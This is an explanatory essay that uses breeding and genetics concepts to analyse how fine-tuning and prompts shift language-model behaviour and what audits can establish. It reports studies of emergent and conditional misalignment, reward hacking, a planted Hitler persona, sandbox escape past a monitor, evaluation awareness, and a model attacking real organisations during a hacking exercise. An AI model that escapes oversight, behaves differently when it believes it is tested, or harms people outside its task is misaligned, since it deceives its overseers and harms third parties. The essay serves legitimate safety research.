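A comparison should first specify the versions of the models, the settings, the kinds of context and the number of cases of each. (How to choose the contexts is a separate problem.) It should then give the results for each kind of context before any average. If a tester ran A and B on 400 invoices of each kind and got exactly the expected results, the table would look like this:

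| Invoices | Errors, A | Errors, B | A minus B, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 10% | 30% | −20 points (−25 to −15) |
| Scanned | 20% | 30% | −10 points (−16 to −4) |
| Handwritten | 60% | 30% | +30 points (+23 to +37) |

The intervals treat the two models' errors as independent. None of them includes zero, so the crossing is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. With only 40 invoices of each kind, the interval for scanned invoices would run from −29 to +9, and the tester should say that it is unknown which model does better on them. Similarly, if the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard is smaller than the typical effect of rewording the prompt, it is more accurate to call them tied.

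The intervals account only for chance in which invoices were sampled. To find out whether the differences depend on how the instructions are worded, the tester needs to repeat the comparison with several wordings, and with several judges if a model does the grading. The tester should report how much A's lead varies across these wordings and judges, and whether the conclusion applies only to them or also to others like them.

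Averages come last, each with the mix that produced it. Where norms cross, the most useful addition is the mix at which the order reverses. A makes fewer errors than B overall if

0.3 × (handwritten share) < 0.2 × (typed share) + 0.1 × (scanned share)

A is therefore the better choice when less than 25 per cent of the invoices are handwritten, and B is better when more than 40 per cent are. Between those limits, the better choice depends on how many of the remaining invoices are scanned. Readers who know the rough mix of their own invoices can choose a model without repeating the test.

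## How training in some contexts changes behaviour in others

A developer whose model misreads handwritten invoices can fine-tune it on handwriting. The model uses the same weights to process typed invoices, so errors on those may fall, rise or stay the same. Cattle breeders have a similar problem when they select cows on farms with rich feed and sell the offspring to farms that have only pasture.

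### One trait in two environments as two traits

In 1952 the geneticist Douglas Falconer suggested treating a trait measured in two environments as two traits, correlated to the extent that the same genes affect both. Sara Via and Russell Lande developed the idea in 1985. De Villemereuil and Chevin call it the character-state approach. It uses an expected value for each environment instead of a fitted curve, so the environments need no natural order. Their example is the different plants an insect feeds on, and most of a language model's contexts also have no natural order.

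On this view, selection in one environment also changes the trait in the other. In Lande's equation, Δz̄ = Gβ, the matrix G now contains the trait's genetic variance in each environment and the covariance between environments. If breeders select only in environment 1, then

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ and Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁, so Δz₂ = (G₁₂ / G₁₁) · Δz₁

Suppose milk yield has a genetic variance of 4 on rich feed and 1 on pasture, with a covariance of 1. If breeders select for yield on rich feed and raise the average there by 2 units, the average on pasture will also rise by 0.5, which is called the correlated response. The difference in yield between rich feed and pasture grows by 1.5 units, so the average reaction norm becomes steeper even though nobody selected for steepness. With a covariance of −1, the yield on pasture would fall by 0.5.

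Rauw and Gomez-Raya describe a study of dairy cows in New Zealand that fits this pattern. Cows of overseas, mostly North American, descent came from herds that breeders had selected on large amounts of concentrated feed. They produced more milk than local cows, but their yield also depended more on conditions. The overseas cows ranked higher in high-yielding herds, while New Zealand Jerseys, selected on pasture, ranked higher in low-yielding ones. The breeds' histories also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that selection on rich feed caused the steeper reaction norm.

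For a small step of gradient descent, JJᵀ takes the place of G. Fine-tuning in one context should therefore also change behaviour in other contexts where the same weight changes alter the output, and a developer may not think to check those contexts.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. It sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, neither of which appeared in the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of answers were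 misaligned, and 65 per cent when the prompts resembled a coding task.

Two control datasets used similar requests. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code as before, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. The second control matters more because only the context of the code differed from the original training data. Betley and colleagues suggested that a stated purpose explains the insecure code without malicious intent on the assistant's part.

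The effect had not entirely disappeared. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and put the test questions inside a message about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", the rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1 per cent. It stayed near zero in models trained on secure code. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent.

They found the same pattern after two common remedies, which are to mix harmless conversations into the training data and to train on harmless conversations afterwards. The cue in these tests was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

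| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and it can arise without training on code. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes containing poison. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

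The cattle example suggests why mixing harmless data into training can hide the problem. Let environment 1 be coding contexts and environment 2 ordinary conversation, with the same G as before. Training on insecure code alone, with β = (1, 0), raises misalignment by 4 units in coding contexts and by 1 in conversation. Adding harmless chat creates pressure against misalignment in conversation only, so β = (1, −1). The changes are then 4 − 1 = 3 in coding contexts and 1 − 1 = 0 in conversation, so three quarters of the effect in coding contexts remains while the side effect in conversation disappears. These numbers are invented, and long fine-tuning is not a small step, but this outcome is possible whenever the correlation is below 1.

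The same pattern has appeared in reinforcement learning. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, a model learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

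### How widely the effect spreads

The eight questions that most studies use give only a rough idea of what has changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested each result for eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They left out test items from the same domain as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, their measure is

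Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 0 to 50 per cent and a rise from 50 to 75 per cent both score 0.5.

Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored low because the training method added small trainable matrices to only some parts of the network, leaving a large part of this model's unusual architecture unchanged. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost 7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be errors caused by reduced capability.

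Training on insecure code, the original cause, produced an average rate of 0.00 on the standard eight questions in these models, although discrimination rose by 0.18. More generally, Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions. The typical difference within a pair was 0.28 on the behaviour where the two models differed most, four times what chance in the selection of test items would produce. They trained each combination only once, so luck in training may explain part of the difference, but a single rate is still a poor summary of correlated responses.

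Some earlier findings may also depend on superficial features of the data. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, mainly because of a difference in reply length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could be repeatedly misaligned and realigned.

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character the network already represents. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. If erosion fully explained the effect, a misaligned model should do badly on the same questions as the base model, which never had that training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.30 between the two models'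 harmlessness scores on individual questions. Erosion may therefore contribute, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Their other experiment comes closer to predicting a correlated response. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a network's internal activity at the end of each training and test prompt, and measured how far the test prompts' activity lay along the main directions of the training prompts' activity. After fine-tuning, they checked how well the changes in the training prompts' activity could reproduce the change for each test prompt. In the middle of the network, the first measure accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in the second, compared with 3 per cent when they used random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for only 26 per cent. Prompts that the network already processed similarly changed together, at least in the three combinations of model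 and data they examined, all from one model family. This result predicts changes in internal activity, but does not go as far as predicting bad behaviour.

### Tying a behaviour to an instruction

Developers can also use the dependence on context to limit what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with an unwanted trait, added an instruction to show that trait, and then tested the models without the instruction. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When every training example included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals.

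In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After training, the model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When only the Spanish answers were paired with the instruction during training, the model reliably answered in French.

The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets, which contained insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Misalignment on unrelated questions nearly vanished in all three cases, though the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had learned.

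Tan and colleagues think that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Gradient descent pushes up the score of a target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If p for a Spanish word is 0.01, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish has raised p to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, so training does little more to reinforce Spanish. Two of their results support this. A similarly worded instruction that didn't describe the unwanted behaviour gave no protection. Once they had taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" protected against learning to speak Spanish, although a matching test with Alice and capital letters worked less well.

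The explanation is less convincing for emergent misalignment. In tests reported in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), such instructions often failed to produce the bad behaviour before fine-tuning, possibly because the models refused. An instruction that doesn't raise p can't reduce the push. Part of the benefit may arise because training under one fixed prompt ties any learned behaviour to that prompt, which is then absent during testing. A fair test therefore needs a placebo, an instruction unrelated to the trait. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* included one and found an additional benefit from instructions that ask for the trait. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from around 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent.

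The behaviour comes back when the instruction is given again. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with such an instruction cheated on a programming task nearly 100 per cent of the time with the instruction and almost never without it. This is a problem because other prompts can also bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, inoculated against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, also gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

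Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers, a method called inoculation. When they repeated the instruction with unrelated questions, the models sometimes gave misaligned answers, but two changes to the training made this less common. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if it had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. Both changes bring the experiments closer to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. But they tested without the training instruction, so that figure doesn't show how the models behave when a prompt resembles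 that instruction.

### Canalisation and irrelevant wording

Sometimes breeders and developers want a trait to stay the same across environments. In 1942 Waddington wrote that development is generally canalised, meaning it tends to "bring about one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions". Ivan Schmalhausen had independently published a similar idea in the Soviet Union in 1938. Rauw and Gomez-Raya distinguish environmental canalisation, which is insensitivity to outside disturbances, from genetic canalisation, which is insensitivity to mutations. A canalised trait has a flat reaction norm over some range of environments.

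For a language model, the obvious disturbance to resist is a change of wording that leaves the question the same. The usual training method is to include several wordings of each instruction. Consistency training goes further and penalises differences between the resulting outputs. If P₁ and P₂ are the model's output probabilities under two wordings and M is their average, a common penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

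JS = ½ KL[P₁ ‖ M] + ½ KL[P₂ ‖ M]

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The model minimises this together with its ordinary training loss.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared such methods on four models. The penalty made models consistent on data like the training data, but the gain did not carry over to other data. A method that aligned the network's internal representations of different wordings also failed to transfer. In terms of the cattle example, training flattened the reaction norm in the contexts it covered and produced little correlated response elsewhere.

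Sadrieh also examined why training on many wordings is inefficient. For 57 per cent of the parameters, at least two wordings of the same instruction pushed the value in opposite directions, and averaging the pushes discarded about a fifth of their total size. Sadrieh's alternative, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest pushes, finds the direction of most of the rest and averages only the pushes in that direction. If three wordings push a parameter by +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.33, while Prompt-TIES uses 2.5. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops pushes at random and enlarges the others to compensate.

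When training could change all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on more wordings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variation. On average, 54 per cent of the variation came from the interaction between wording and example. A wording that helped with one question often hurt with another, so searching for the single best prompt can't eliminate the variation.

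### When a flat norm is a fault

A model that gives the same answer to every question has a perfectly flat reaction norm, so its consistency penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero if two wordings lead to the same wrong answer. The rest of the training loss favours correct answers, but only on the training examples, so the penalty can train a model to ignore a detail that matters in other examples.

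"I take vitamins. Can I take ibuprofen?" and "I take blood thinners. Can I take ibuprofen?" are worded almost identically, but the answer to the second needs a warning. Developers want a reaction norm that is flat within each group of equivalent contexts but free to change between groups. Someone has to decide which contexts are equivalent by judging the task, because no measurement of the model can settle that. Neither a user's insistence nor their profession affects whether a statement is true, but their profession may reasonably affect how technical the explanation should be.

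Suppose developers train a model against sycophancy until it rarely agrees with false statements, however hard the user insists. Its norm for agreement is now flat with respect to insistence, as it should be. But the model may have achieved this by avoiding agreement altogether. The norm would then also be flat with respect to whether the user is right, when it should have remained steep. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports a similar failure on questions about greatest common divisors, where models inoculated against agreeing with a user's false claim rarely went on to give the right answer.

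A change in one trait can keep another constant, so biologists do not treat plasticity and canalisation as opposites. Rauw and Gomez-Raya give the example of protein turnover, the rate at which an animal breaks down and replaces its proteins. This rate varies with diet, infection and injury, which helps keep the animal's overall condition stable. Likewise, a model has to use different words with users who write in French and users who write in English to be equally helpful to both. Whether a flat norm is desirable therefore depends on which trait the tester measures.

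### Hidden differences between similar networks

Canalisation can also hide differences between genotypes, which biologists call cryptic genetic variation. Schmalhausen pointed out that selection acts only on the parts of a reaction norm that the environment exposes, while the other parts drift. Two lineages may then look the same in their usual environment but develop differently in a new one. Ng and Kinjo describe simulations by Espinosa-Soto and colleagues in which populations that were more robust to mutation had more varied genotypes and, after a large change in the environment, produced a wider range of phenotypes.

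Neural networks can differ in the same way. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, one network may learn to recognise the animal and another the grass. The two give the same answers on ordinary test photographs but different answers for a cow on a beach. In 2019 Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same data with different random seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary test varied by little more than a percentage point, but on sentences that swapped subject and object it ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

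Much larger models still show such differences. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times, varying only the random seed, on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. These answers all had a distinctive format, and a system prompt during training told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then asked each model its name, using the same format but no system prompt. Four of the ten models never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so at most 1 per cent of the time. When the system prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models still never made the claim, but others made it up to 90 per cent of the time.

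The instruction to be funny was harmless and did not occur in the training data, so training did not determine how the models should respond to it. The size of the hidden differences also depended on the inoculation prompt used in training. With another prompt, about a well-known person from the twentieth century, every run suppressed the claim, and it returned only under prompts very close to the original. The models were all trained on an unusual dataset designed to plant a persona, so the range from 0 to 90 per cent does not show how much ordinary assistants differ from seed to seed.

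Cryptic mutations build up over many generations, while networks trained from the same starting weights differ because of chance events in a single training run, such as the order of the examples. Both kinds of variation persist because neither selection nor training penalises them in the usual conditions.

### What the biological concepts predict

Much of this only redescribes the findings. Calling a model's insensitivity to wording "canalisation" does not explain it, and the character-state view does not explain why a stated legitimate purpose should matter more than some other sentence in the prompt. The idea of a malicious character explains this better, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice. The biological concepts also don't help predict which prompts will bring a behaviour back. In the experiments with the Hitler persona, even "Never adopt any unexpected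 characters" brought the behaviour back in some models, although it means the opposite of the training instruction.

The theory of correlated responses predicts that equal selection pressures have equal side effects in both directions, because G is symmetric (G₁₂ = G₂₁). With the values for milk yield, one unit of selection in either environment, rich feed or pasture, raises the yield in the other by 1. If the theory holds for fine-tuning, training a model to be sycophantic should increase false statements of fact about as much as equally strong training on false statements increases sycophancy. This could be tested because Domingues and colleagues used training sets aimed at each of these behaviours, although equalising the pressure would be difficult. The same prediction follows from the symmetry of JJᵀ, without any biology. A clear asymmetry would mean that fine-tuning takes the network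 too far for the small-step equation to apply.

In the simulations of gene networks, populations that were more robust to mutation also tended to be more robust to small environmental changes, but they varied more after a large change. If neural networks are similar, small changes to the weights should have less effect on models trained to ignore differences in wording. Several such models, trained with different seeds, should also agree more closely than ordinary models on familiar prompts and disagree more on very unfamiliar ones. Neither prediction follows from the definition of a reaction norm. The second is doubtful, because a single training run has no counterpart to the generations over which hidden mutations accumulate. Researchers could test it with Sadrieh's methods by training several models with Prompt-TIES and several without it, using different seeds, and comparing how much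 the models in each group disagree as the prompts become less like the training data.

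## What an audit of finitely many contexts can establish

Models that agree in familiar contexts can differ in unfamiliar ones, and an audit covers only a tiny share of the contexts in which a model may be used. An auditor therefore has to decide how far the results extend. Researchers who raise animals in two or three environments have the same problem, and they have often responded by stating the limits of what a genotype can produce.

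### Reaction ranges and reaction norms

Those limits are the genotype's reaction range, which is different from its reaction norm. Steven Platt and Charles Sanislow warned against confusing the two in a 1988 paper on the misinterpretation of animal research. They argued that observing a norm in some environments doesn't let us predict what the genotype will do in others.

An experiment that Cooper and Zubek published in 1958 makes a good example. They raised young rats from two lines, one bred from good maze runners and one from poor ones, in three kinds of cage, and then counted the rats' errors in a maze:

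| Line | Bare cage | Ordinary cage | Enriched cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bred from good maze runners | 170 | 117 | 111 |
| Bred from poor maze runners | 170 | 164 | 120 |

The two lines had nearly the same range of errors across the cages tested, but in ordinary cages the second line made 40 per cent more errors than the first. The first line may also be able to do better than 111 errors. A fourth kind of cage might produce a lower number, or reveal a new difference between the lines.

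Voelkl and Würbel think the same limitation helps to explain failed replications in medicine. Researchers at the drug company Bayer could fully replicate only 14 of 67 published findings. Laboratories standardise their animals and conditions so strictly that each experiment covers a narrow stretch of one reaction norm, and a second laboratory may be measuring a different stretch. Weak statistics and selective publication could also explain the failures, so the replication figures alone can't show how much standardisation contributes. The limitation still applies directly to a benchmark with one prompt format.

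### What some prompt can produce

For a language model, the range is even less informative than it is for rats. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, has a precise version of the idea. The reachable set of a text x₀ contains every output that some prompt can bring about:

R(x₀) = { y : there is a prompt u for which the model, given u and x₀, outputs y }

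Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, estimated such sets for three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They searched for up to ten tokens that, placed in front of a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen word the model's most probable continuation. They succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the chosen word was the one that came next in the passage, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was already among the model's 75 most probable continuations. Some of the least probable words became the most probable with four or fewer added tokens.

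These results cover single tokens in older models, so they don't prove that a short prompt can produce any long reply. They do suggest that if a trait depends on one word, such as "agree" or "disagree", its range will cover nearly the whole scale in most models. Two models could then have the same range even if one agrees with falsehoods in ordinary use and the other does so only after a string of tokens that no user would type.

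Sampling gives every text some nonzero probability, so requiring only that a model can produce an output is a very weak condition. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce that meaning with near certainty.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) concluded that models are seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks. This appears to contradict Bhargava and colleagues' conclusion mainly because the two groups chose prompts differently. Bhargava and colleagues searched for a prompt that would produce a given output, whereas Cheng and colleagues drew prompts from a distribution and recorded which outputs appeared. An output that some prompt can produce may never appear in such a sample.

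An auditor usually needs to know which contexts produce a behaviour and how common they are. With the norm h(c) and the context shares q(c) as before, the share of contexts in which the behaviour is more likely than some threshold t is

F(t) = Σ q(c), summed over the contexts where h(c) > t

For the everyday sycophant F(0.5) might be 0.1, and for the other model 0.000001. The range is the same for both.

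### Averages, rare behaviours and whole classes

Audit reports make three kinds of claim, which need different evidence:

| Claim | In symbols | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The average over a stated distribution is a | Σ q(c) · h(c) = a | a random sample from q, with an interval |
| A behaviour is rarer than b | Σ q(c) · h(c) < b | a large independent sample from q with few or no cases |
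| No context in class K exceeds t | h(c) ≤ t for every c in K | a test of every member, a proof, or a restriction outside the model |

An audit of finitely many contexts can most easily establish an average. If 30 of 1,000 randomly drawn contexts produce a failure, the estimated failure rate is 3 per cent, give or take about 1 point. This estimate applies only to the distribution the contexts were drawn from, a limit Lewontin also noted for the analysis of variance. Romanou and colleagues found that typing errors and similar changes to words could lower accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, averaged over six benchmarks. Average accuracy on clean text would therefore be too high an estimate for users who type carelessly.

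Voelkl and Würbel describe a correction for experiments carried out in a single laboratory, which also suits models compared under a single system prompt. The standard error of the difference becomes

SE = √( s² · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) + 2 · s²_GxE )

where s² is the variance between cases, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases, and s²_GxE is the variance of the interaction between genotype and laboratory, or here between model and system prompt. With s² = 0.21 and 400 cases for each model, the usual error is 3.2 percentage points. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 5 points, the error rises to 7.8, and more cases can't remove the added part. The auditor has to estimate the interaction from other system prompts.

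Averages also depend on which runs are counted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts. Earlier models had stayed below 15 per cent. But the 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in 0.36 × 0.45, or about 16 per cent. That is the better measure of what the model did when told to escape, though the 45 per cent figure better reflects what it can do when it tries.

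For a rare and serious behaviour, the average is often zero in the sample, and what matters is how high the true rate could still be. If the model fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand contexts without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. A service with a million conversations a day could have 3,000 failures a day and still be within that bound. An auditor who wanted a bound of one in a million would need three million contexts without a failure.

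Repeating the same contexts doesn't help much. Suppose 1 per cent of contexts make the model fail every time and the rest never do. A sample of 100 contexts misses all the bad ones 37 per cent of the time, even if the auditor runs each context ten times. A sample of 1,000 different contexts misses them about once in 23,000 audits. The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on the grader. If the grader recognises only 60 per cent of failures, the bound for 1,000 contexts with no detected failures rises from 3/1,000 to 3/600, or 0.5 per cent.

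Cheng and colleagues extend the calculation to several behaviours at once. To be confident, with error probability δ, of seeing every one of N possible behaviours that has a probability of at least p, a tester needs

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

samples, and at least N of them. For ten behaviours, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 528. The result assumes nothing about how the model works, which makes it very general. Cheng and colleagues describe an output missing from such a sample as unreachable with probability 1 − δ, but this is too strong. The theorem ignores outputs rarer than p, and it covers only the distribution of prompts that the tester sampled. Such an output may still be reachable with a prompt outside the sample.

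A random sample can't prove a claim about every context in a class, though a single counterexample refutes it. If the class is small, the auditor can test all of it. For example, twenty questions in five wordings make 100 contexts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than 1 per cent of the time in each, the same formula with N = 100 requires 757 runs per context. For a class such as "all requests in English", the auditor needs an argument that doesn't depend on sampling. Such an argument can come from the software around the model. A support agent with no access to a refund tool can't issue refunds in any context. This is a fact about the system, like a mask on a disposition, and a model with the same weights could still produce the request.

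### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Recording only whether each context produced a failure discards information, because a context with a failure probability of 1 in 100 and one with a probability of 1 in 100 million will both usually pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each context's failure probability, which they call the elicitation probability. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, this probability is the reaction norm's value in that context. They used the highest values in a small sample of contexts to forecast the highest value in a much larger one.

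The method turns each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are in the sample. In effect, −ln p for the worst context shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of contexts grows tenfold. Suppose that in 1,000 contexts the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, the exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 contexts is then 10^−2.67, or 0.2 per cent, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 1.7 per cent. A test that drew one reply from each of the original 1,000 contexts would almost certainly have recorded no failures at all.

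Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

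The forecasting method did better when no adversary was involved. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants and measured how often each made the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had raised the probability above one half, they were off by 0.14.

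Small probabilities also add up. For n conversations with failure probabilities p₁ to p_n, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

If each of a million conversations has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent, even though no single context looks dangerous.

All of this assumes that the test contexts come from the same distribution as the contexts in use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, and they note that adversaries adapt to the model. The method also assumes that the extreme scores follow a particular curve and that the sample is large enough to reveal it. This is reasonable for a norm that rises gradually as requests become more extreme, but it would fail for a switch-like norm that stays near zero until some rare cue appears, because the sample would contain no sign of the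 jump. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas a large service may handle billions of requests.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model's recognition that it is being tested is such a cue, and it can distinguish test contexts from use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Help Net Security's November 2026 coverage of the model's release, Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

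Suppose an audit of 3,000 contexts finds no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. If the model classified 96 per cent of those contexts as probable tests, and behaves differently when it does so, only the other 120 show how it behaves otherwise. The upper bound for those is 3/120, or 2.5 per cent, and even this assumes that the 120 resemble ordinary use in other ways.

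That calculation is a worst case. A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it. The 96 per cent figure covers only tests, so an auditor would also need the rate in real conversations. If the model suspects tests just as often there, it would meet the same cue in both settings. Most importantly, a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same whether or not it is a test. Anthropic has published one measurement relevant to this distinction. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal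 activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

At face value, awareness often affected what the model did. But cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. A judge's finding that a thought was connected to a choice doesn't establish that the choice would have been different without the thought.

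The direction can't be assumed either. A model may be more careful if it thinks it is being observed, so that a test underestimates its failures, but it may be less careful if it thinks nothing around it is real. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

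Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident for AISI by rebuilding it in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so a mistaken belief that everything was simulated can't be the whole explanation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

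Bad behaviour in a test the model recognises shows that its reaction norm is high in at least one context, and the model may also believe it is being tested during real work. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence about contexts the model doesn't recognise as tests. Later models behaved better than Mythos 5, but good test results could come from either better training or awareness of being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement.

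The direct way to settle such a dispute is to give the model matched contexts that differ only in how much they resemble a test, and compare how often the behaviour occurs. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models that sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. This is evidence that invariance can fail, but it doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

### How far METR thought the evidence went

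An outside organisation has assessed a general claim by Anthropic about its models' dispositions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Two of its supporting claims are that unknown, severe misalignment that is "pervasive" is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that is "context-dependent" is low.

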